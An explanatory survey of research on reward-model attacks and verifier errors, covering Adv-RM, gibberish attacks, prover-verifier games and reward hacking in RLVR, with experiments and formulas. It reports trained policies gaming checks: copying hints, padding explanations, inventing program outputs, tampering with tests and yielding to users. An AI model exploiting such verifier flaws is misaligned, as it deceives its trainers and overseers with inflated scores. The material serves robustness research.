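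The target is the reward model under attack, and the gold score represents what people really want. For an attack to succeed, the target must rank the first of two answers higher while the gold score ranks the second higher. The gold score can come from people, a language-model judge or another reward model.

This can happen by chance if the two answers are almost equally good, so for some tests the researchers add a strict criterion based on ordinary answers to the same question. The target must score the attacker's answer above its average score for the ordinary answers, and the attacker's gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the ordinary answers' average gold score. The paper describes this as the bottom 5% of ordinary answers, though it would be the bottom 2.5% if the gold scores followed a bell curve.

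### The attacker's reward

Training the attacker on human verdicts would mean asking people to judge many thousands of answers. Adv-RM instead uses a second reward model, called the comparison model here. Both models' scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

One could simply reward the attacker when the two models disagree. But they may agree that an answer is good and disagree only about how good it is. Adv-RM's reward for an answer a avoids this:

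$$r(a)=\begin{cases} R_{\text{target}}(a)-\lambda\,R_{\text{comparison}}(a) & \text{if } R_{\text{target}}(a)>m\\[2pt] R_{\text{target}}(a)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here m is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the question, and C is a large penalty for falling short of it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments, so the attacker gains much more by lowering the comparison model's score than by raising the target's. (The paper gives C as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the minus sign is presumably a slip.)

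Suppose m is 0, λ is 10 and C is 25.

| Answer | Target's score | Comparison model's score | Simple difference | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the models disagree about how good | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad, but the target scores it above average | 1 | −1 | 2 | 11 |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −1 | −3 | 2 | −26 |

With the simple difference as its reward, the attacker would choose the good answer. Without the threshold, the third answer would get a reward of −1 + 30 = 29, and the attacker would learn to write bad answers that don't fool the reward model. In an experiment on the questions used to train the attacker, the full method met the strict criterion 92.9% of the time, compared with 16.4% without the extra weight and 0% without the threshold.

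The attacker is a small chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained further by reinforcement learning. The researchers filter the answers it writes during training. They keep an answer only if the target scores it above m and the weighted difference between the models is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If the differences followed a bell curve, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the second test. Without the filter, the success rate was 73.3%.

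### A reward model in place of people

To test the attack cheaply, Bukharin and colleagues used a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). One large reward model, the gold model, stands in for human judges. It labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train smaller reward models on these labels. They can then train a policy against a small model and check every answer with the gold model.

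Gao and colleagues used the design to study over-optimization, which happens when a policy's answers get worse even though the reward model's score keeps rising. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

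$$\text{best of } n:\; d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Both α and β depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models, so the gold score began to fall at a greater distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

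Adv-RM's synthetic test used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a leading reward model from NVIDIA, as the gold model. The researchers used it to relabel a public set of answer pairs, then trained the target and comparison models on these labels. The two trained models differed only in the random order of their training data.

In such a test, the gold score is correct by definition, so the test measures how well the target copies the gold model rather than how well it matches human judgments. Gao and colleagues warned that results may not carry over to real settings, partly because reward models' errors are correlated. They also doubted that their policies were capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, which Adv-RM trains a model to do.

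### Why attacks near an existing text understate the weakness

Bukharin and colleagues compared five attacks on 128 test questions.

| Attack | Success, pairwise criterion | Success, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary over-optimization | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| Word substitution (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Answer taken from an unrelated question | 0% | 0% |

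Adv-RM wrote four answers per question and submitted the one with the largest weighted difference. TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, had at least 50 attempts per answer and never met the strict criterion. If a tester had used only word substitution, the target would have looked completely robust by that criterion.

Word substitution fails because it starts with an ordinary answer and tries to keep the meaning. The edited answer is usually about as good as the original, so its gold score stays close to average, but the strict criterion requires an answer much worse than average. As with norm balls, the 0% success rate reflects the attacker's limits more than the target's robustness.

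The over-optimized policy also had no limit on distance, and it trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, but it still mostly wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting. It was rewarded only for a high score from the target, and the easiest way to get one is often to write a fairly good answer. Adv-RM did better because its reward also favoured answers that another model scored badly.

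The attackers also had very different resources. Training the Adv-RM attacker took about 192 GPU-hours, and the attacker could learn from a second reward model that TextFooler never used. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the limit on distance.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that then ranked near the top of RewardBench. There is no gold score for real preferences, so four people and two language models compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded according to each.

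| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

The paper reports success rates of over 80%. The average rate from human ratings, 87%, is above that threshold, but the rates for some targets and some judges are not. People rated about 50 pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced an answer. With so few pairs, the 78.9% figure has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so the true rate could be above 80%.

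The 24% is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that language-model judges may be vulnerable to the same attacks as the target. That is plausible here because the target and the judge are both Llama models, and DeepSeek-R1's 71% is much closer to the human figure. But DeepSeek-R1 isn't a reliable substitute for people either. It counted 56% of the word-substitution attacks on the Skywork model as successful, while people counted 20% and Llama 405B only 2%.

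Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to some long answers that had nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to answers without punctuation. Some attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models.

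In these failures, the reward model gives a high score to an answer that readers would like less, but that answer is not always incorrect. An answer without punctuation, for example, may still be true. Testing a judge of correctness would also require checking what the answers claim.

### When disagreement indicates a bad answer

Adv-RM assumes that a large disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer. In the synthetic test, this was true of the attacker's answers, where the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70, but the correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary answers.

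A simple model explains the difference. Suppose each reward model's score is the answer's true quality g plus an error e of its own. The difference between the two scores is then

$$R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{comparison}} = (g+e_{\text{target}})-(g+e_{\text{comparison}}) = e_{\text{target}}-e_{\text{comparison}}$$

Subtracting one reward model's score from another's cancels out the answer's quality, so if the models' errors are unrelated to quality, they are as likely to disagree about a good answer as about a bad one.

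The attacker keeps the target's scores in the usual range while pushing the comparison model's scores far down. Nearly all the variation in disagreement then comes from the comparison model, so a larger disagreement means a lower score from that model. A correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and the gold scores is roughly what we would expect if the comparison model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the gold scores.

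A common defence trains a policy on the average score of several reward models minus a penalty for disagreement between them. Early in training, most answers are still ordinary, and the penalty lowers the scores of good and bad answers alike. Bukharin and colleagues suggest using disagreement to find attacks instead of penalizing it throughout training.

### Retraining on the attacks

The repair turns each attack into a training pair, with the attacker's answer labelled worse and an ordinary answer that the target scored above average labelled better. Nobody checks these labels. In the synthetic test, over 99% of the attacks on training questions met the pairwise criterion, so few labels would have been wrong. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, people didn't confirm about a fifth of the attacks, and some of those pairs could train a reward model to prefer the worse answer.

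The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, then trained a new reward model from scratch and a new attacker against it. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. In the synthetic test, adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. Two rounds tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

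Policies trained against the repaired reward model took longer to start reward hacking, or raising their scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Training could continue for three times as many steps before this happened according to the paper's introduction, but two to three times as many according to its results section. Two language models and a reward model judged when the answers got worse, without human judges. In the synthetic test, the best gold score a policy reached was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. The main benefit was that the score fell less afterwards.

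A standard benchmark would hardly have revealed the improvement. The repaired model scored 84.0% on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.3%.

Several later projects also train judges on the errors a search finds. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model's scores to guide a language model towards answers that the reward model misjudges. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a checker of individual reasoning steps against an opponent, because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained against the resulting reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

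### What the repaired model may still get wrong

The attack fails after two rounds, which shows that the repaired model withstands this attacker, with this reward and this comparison model. Other attackers may still succeed. Dunn and colleagues' image generator could still find apparent errors in a classifier after 30 rounds of repair, so the attack's failure after only two may mean that Adv-RM's attacker is limited.

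The repair also makes the attacker's task harder for a reason that has little to do with correctness. Each added pair trains the target to score an answer low because the comparison model did. As the two models come to agree, the attacker runs out of disagreements to exploit, even if both are wrong about the same answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss an attack if all the reward models wrongly score it highly.

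Better statistics can't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. The proof takes any function h of the answer and writes judge j's score in two ways:

$$R_j(a) = g(a)+e_j(a) = \big[g(a)+h(a)\big]+\big[e_j(a)-h(a)\big]$$

Suppose every judge gives an extra point for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if the judges were unbiased and confident answers were one point better. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs outside information, such as a human verdict or a known correct answer.

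Adding judges helps only with errors that they don't share. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error in the average score of J judges has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With ρ at 0.5, the variance of the judges' average error is 0.75σ² for two judges and 0.505σ² for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5σ². A search for high-scoring answers can exploit the remaining error. For bell-shaped errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the best-scoring of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2 log K) standard deviations of this error on average, leaving aside any constant bias. The limit is 2.1 standard deviations for 10 answers and 4.3 for 10,000.

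*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on their average approaches the ideal policy as the number of models grows, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure when four language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the judges' average score kept rising. The judges were not fully independent, because one of them was the model being trained.

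Shared errors may also explain part of a later result. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, the Hacker, against an Auditor that examines the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious answers while a policy trains. The paper compares this method with Adv-RM, using Llama-3.1-8B as the policy.

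| Reward used in training | Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | Games the tests in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share from their training data. Those biases explain at most part of the gap, because retraining a reward model on the Hacker's answers closed less than half of it, and the Auditor, which checks answers during training, closed the rest. The Auditor is fixed while the policy trains, so a policy that trained for longer might learn to evade it.

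### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Adv-RM needs a comparison model because a fluent answer with a high score might be good. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the text meaningless. The attacker writes an answer, and a program replaces every word fragment with another according to a fixed table. The reward model scores only the scrambled text, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to raise that score.

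The target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. On 100 questions, answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.5. With two different tables, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question 97.6% and 100% of the time. Random word fragments averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answer. The target therefore gave random nonsense low scores, and it took a search to find gibberish that it scored highly.

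A policy that starts by writing ordinary text is unlikely to end up writing this sort of gibberish, especially if a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. A simple check for readable language would probably stop most of it. But the result shows that Adv-RM's attacker, which writes with an ordinary language model, explores only some of the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack a reward model that Adv-RM had repaired, so nobody knows whether the repair would help against gibberish.

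### Prover-verifier games

An attacker can learn to write convincing wrong answers without a comparison model if the questions have known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. In both roles, it earned a reward for solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, rated as convincing, but the final answer had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. A program checked each final answer against the known one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far.

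Like Adv-RM, the most successful version of the training rewarded the sneaky role only for solutions that scored above average. Among those, a wrong solution earned more the more convincing it was, and a correct one lost points. Anything below average received a fixed penalty. Another version prioritized being wrong over being convincing, and the number of steps needed to fool the verifier no longer rose steadily from round to round. The researchers suspect that the sneaky and helpful roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A reward model retrained on Adv-RM's attacks could likewise learn to recognize them by their style.

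Kirchner and colleagues tested robustness more broadly than Adv-RM's developers did. They trained separate attackers with three different rewards and counted the training steps each needed to fool a verifier. This is like timing contractors as they attack an injury classifier, except that the attacker is a model. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attacker fooled it within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Two of them could still fool a verifier ten times smaller until the fourth round. The researchers nevertheless describe their test attacks as "far from complete".

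In a pilot study, people with little time to check also became worse at spotting the sneaky model's errors in later rounds. The researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws, but if the pattern is real, the errors that remain after training a verifier are also harder for people to find.

Training the helpful model to write clearer solutions left it less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. A sneaky version of the rewriting model receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a different one.

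The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9%. A model trained by a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues reached only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score. The sneaky model needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The experiment had only two rounds, and no people tested whether the solutions had become easier to check.

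## Verifiers whose errors a model learns to use in training

Training rewarded the sneaky prover and Adv-RM's attacker for answers that were both bad and convincing. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for being wrong, but the model can still learn to exploit a verifier just as thoroughly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on automatic checks. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier part wrong, so the model could earn the full reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

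Moya and colleagues had made the exploit easy to find. They put it in the prompt, and they had first trained the model on examples that were 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers it would reject. But the reward was the same for correct answers and for wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so a rising score can't show which kind is becoming more common. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%, the share of all answers that are correct falls from 42% to 32%.

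The paper also derives a condition for the wrong share to grow. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number for each kind of answer (correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected), the wrong share grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already wrong. This is because training rewards the more common kind of accepted answer more often, which increases its lead. In a neural network, different kinds of answer share parameters, so the threshold can be different. In simulations with a slightly richer policy, correctness kept improving when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

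### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of verifier error. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, if a verifier accepts every wrong answer with a probability of one in five, a policy cannot learn to make its wrong answers more likely to pass. A systematic error depends on a feature of the question or answer, such as a format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the verifier's error rates can change greatly during training even though the verifier stays the same.

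A common summary of a verifier's errors is J, its true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate:

$$J = P(V=1\mid c=1) - P(V=1\mid c=0)$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a verifier that accepts everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0. If all errors are random, J also measures how strongly the verifier pushes the policy in the right direction. Suppose a share p of the answers to a question are correct and the false acceptance rate is f. The average reward is then f + Jp. A correct answer scores J(1 − p) above this on average, and a wrong one scores Jp below it. With a perfect verifier, the same gaps are 1 − p and p. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones therefore pushes the policy the right way with half the force. (Many training methods also divide by the spread of scores within the group, which adds another factor.)

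Experiments collected by Gupta and Joshi fit this theory fairly well. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems even when researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were right. When they reversed half of the verdicts (J = 0), the model did not learn. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, and in experiments on code, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. Purely random rewards, however, raised one Qwen model's score on the same mathematics problems by 21.4 points, and researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the problems.

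### A perfect verifier with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one error at a time in an otherwise perfect verifier. Training ran for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 sums per step. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

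| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
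| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. OLMo was a partial exception. It finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, though a longer run might have closed some of that gap.

Systematic rejections also did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both then improved at arithmetic.

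Systematic acceptances were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. All four answers to a sum then usually got the same reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right value. This halves the range of wrong answers the verifier accepts and lowers its initial error rate, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because a one-sided error trains the model to overestimate or underestimate.

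The two trigger words had such different effects because models learned different habits along with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly calculated correctly, while one rewarded for "python" learned to write a short program followed by an invented output. For the sum above, the "python" model answered −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and with a larger OLMo model of 32 billion parameters. But a Qwen model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" at all, and its training went almost as if the verifier were perfect. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the word.

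### Which triggers do the most damage

To predict the outcome for a given trigger t, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{a\in S_t}A^*(a)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger. A*(a) is how far an answer's true score lies above the average for its question, measured in standard deviations. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than others and negative if they tend to be worse. C(t) can be calculated from a sample of the model's answers and a correct verdict on each, without a training run.

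They sampled 9,216 answers, picked 51 three-word phrases, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the planted trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern. The last column gives the share of correct answers at the end of training.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Advantage × frequency | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
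| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product distinguishes the last two phrases, which go with bad answers about equally strongly but are not equally common. It doesn't rank all four phrases by harm, because the least harmful has a product of −0.008, between −0.017 for a total collapse and 0.011 for a moderate loss. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately. A phrase that goes with good answers spreads and stops progress early whether it is common or rare, while one that goes with bad answers causes collapse if it is common and fades away if it is rare.

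It is less clear why the rare, harmful phrase fades. The paper attributes this to the true reward not reinforcing the phrase. But the flawed verifier accepts every answer that contains the phrase, so it should reinforce the phrase whenever another answer in the group fails. Even the "rare" phrases appeared in at least 5% of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about an exploit that a policy finds once in 10,000 attempts.

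A rare exploit gets a strong push when it does appear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the size of this push for a group of K answers of which the verifier accepts k, when the training method divides by the spread of scores:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

When the policy samples 16 answers to a problem, an accepted answer's advantage, which scales its training update, is 3.75 if it is the only one accepted, 1.68 if the verifier accepts four, and 0.56 if it accepts twelve. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve without it.

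### Training with an exactly known true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where answers can be partly right, unlike sums, but a program can still compute the true score exactly. The researchers wrote small access-control programs that allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and the data's destination. A language model explains each decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can go through them all and list every smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

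Apart from penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, an explanation's true score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of the cited features that matter and R is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation includes. Suppose three features settle a decision and an explanation cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Then R is 1, P is 0.375 and the score is 0.55.

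The researchers degraded this verifier in seven ways. One version checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so this version gives a perfect score to the padded explanation above.

Their audit needs no policy. They wrote test explanations of known quality for 60 requests, including padded, partial and irrelevant ones, and measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. With a as the worse and b as the better, and ties counting half,

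$$s = P\big(V(a)>V(b)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(V(a)=V(b)\big)$$

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, comparing a random wrong answer with a random correct one gives a selection error of s = (1 − J)/2, so selection error extends J to graded scores. The study also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every explanation in the background. True quality before this training was 0.731.

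| What the verifier checks | Selection error | Average over-scoring | True quality after training | Steps with nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838 | 11 |
| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 | 68 |
| Only R, ignoring irrelevant features | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| The exact score, with 30% of features misread at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
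| The score under outdated access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 | 16 |
| The score, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

A second run with the exact score reached 0.905. With the sufficiency check, the average score on test requests ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with more features, citing 7.5 instead of 6.0, and 8.6 instead of 5.1 in a second run. The explanations got slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem. The policy also learned to pad with the verifier that measured only R.

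The decision-only verifier failed differently: nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated rules and the language-model reader gave inaccurate scores but ranked explanations almost correctly, and they did no measurable harm.

Random misreading did more harm here than random errors did in the arithmetic experiments. It lowered true quality to 0.641, which is below the starting point and the lowest figure in the table. One reason may be that errors accumulate within an explanation. With ten features, a misreading rate of 15% affects about 80% of explanations. At a rate of 5%, true quality still rose to 0.821.

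### What held up in the replications

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple rule to their 13 runs with degraded verifiers. With u as the share of steps that taught the policy something,

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where damage is the true quality lost compared with training on the exact score. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. At equal selection error, then, a verifier that scores too generously does more than twice as much damage. The selection errors in this fit came from an audit made after the 13 runs, although an earlier audit on slightly different requests had given broadly similar figures.

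The researchers rewrote the training program and repeated the work with other settings and a second model, committing to most of their predictions in advance. In all ten new runs with the sufficiency check, the check did damage and the policy padded. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs. The check that measured only R again did more damage than the mild errors, and optimistic verifiers again did more harm than pessimistic ones with the same selection error.

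The amount of damage did not replicate. For the sufficiency check, it was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. In the first new run, the rule predicted 0.311 and the researchers measured 0.084. They tested several technical explanations, such as numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for the difference. Starting skill did matter for one model, whose damage rose from almost nothing to 0.087 after more practice on the task. This suggests that a policy has to be fairly competent before it can exploit this flaw.

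Training on 14 real access-control policies gave similar audit results, but the task was too easy, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero. The trained models all had about 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows how the results would change for much larger ones.

### Verifier errors that shift as models improve

Planted errors stay the same throughout training, but a learned verifier's errors depend on which model writes the answers. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which had no reference answer to work from, had a true rejection rate (the share of wrong answers it rejected) of 0.68 for a weak model and 0.17 for a strong one. If it accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, J would drop from 0.58 to 0.07. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The weak and strong models were separate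 generators rather than one policy at different points in training. An improving policy may well cause the same decline in the true rejection rate, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly.

In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward vanished. Rephrasing shouldn't make valid reasoning invalid, so much of the gain probably came from style. Several other studies found that language-model judges accept answers with no real content, and that policies trained against these judges learn to write such answers.

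One process reward model withstood deliberate attacks that used its gradients, but a policy still learned to exploit it in training. A judge's static accuracy was at best a rough guide to how a policy trained against it would turn out. Policies got worse when trained against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less and better with judges at 92% or more. In another study, however, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate verifier improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

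A model does not always learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors. The tests in a widely used set of programming problems accept some wrong programs. In training, these errors inflated the reward but did not change accuracy on other tests, and the rewarded mistakes did not become more common over 800 steps. The 58 studies provide narrower evidence than their number might suggest, because 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

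### Whether an audit before training can predict the damage

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, a common software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Ray's method generates many incorrect answers of known types, runs them through both the verifier under test and a stricter one, and examines every answer that only the stricter one rejects. Ray tried it on verifiers with deliberately inserted bugs. These verifiers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong requests to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. These rates depend on which bugs Ray chose to insert, so they don't estimate how unreliable real verifiers are.

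Fuzzing also showed which repairs reduced false acceptances. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%, and stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. One existing open-source tool accepted none of 80 faulty requests because it had failed to parse any of them. A verifier can therefore have a low false acceptance rate without judging the answers at all.

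Ray also ran two simple search programs to find answers that scored well. With the buggy mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 15% to 17% of the answers passed the strict check. The programs chose from a fixed pool of templates, and Ray trained no neural network. Fuzzing can show that an exploit exists and that a basic search finds it, but not whether a particular policy will learn it or how much that would reduce accuracy.

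Gupta and Joshi report that, for programming problems with faulty tests, an audit of only 16 sample programs per problem correctly predicted where the tests would reward wrong code. But these errors did not measurably reduce accuracy elsewhere.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the initial error rate nor J predicts how training will turn out. Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as an answer to this negative result. But for accept-or-reject verifiers, selection error and J contain the same information, so the formula can't explain the disagreement. It probably comes from the choice of test answers. A sample of a model's ordinary answers contains few examples of a rare exploit, so a verifier can look accurate on that sample even if the exploit fools it. Arunkumar and colleagues' test set included padded explanations, which the policy later learned to write. They could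 include these explanations because they had designed the verifier's flaw. Someone auditing an unfamiliar verifier would first have to guess the exploit, and fuzzing or an attacker trained to find exploits could supply candidates.

Li and colleagues made a narrower prediction. They studied policies that could cheat on programming and arithmetic tasks by tampering with the tests, and compared ways of using a stronger but more resource-intensive check on some of the accepted answers. At the start of each run, they calculated whether the training update would push the policy towards cheating or away from it. The direction of the push correctly predicted whether cheating would be suppressed in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with preregistered predictions. The size of the push did not reliably predict which method would work best. This agrees with the access-control replications, where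 the audit predicted the type of outcome much better than the amount of damage.

A developer could instead monitor training for trouble, but Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to detect it in general. The verdicts and the updates based on them would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were wrong, because training uses only the verdicts, not whether the answers are actually correct. Detecting the problem requires outside information, as it does for errors that several judges share.

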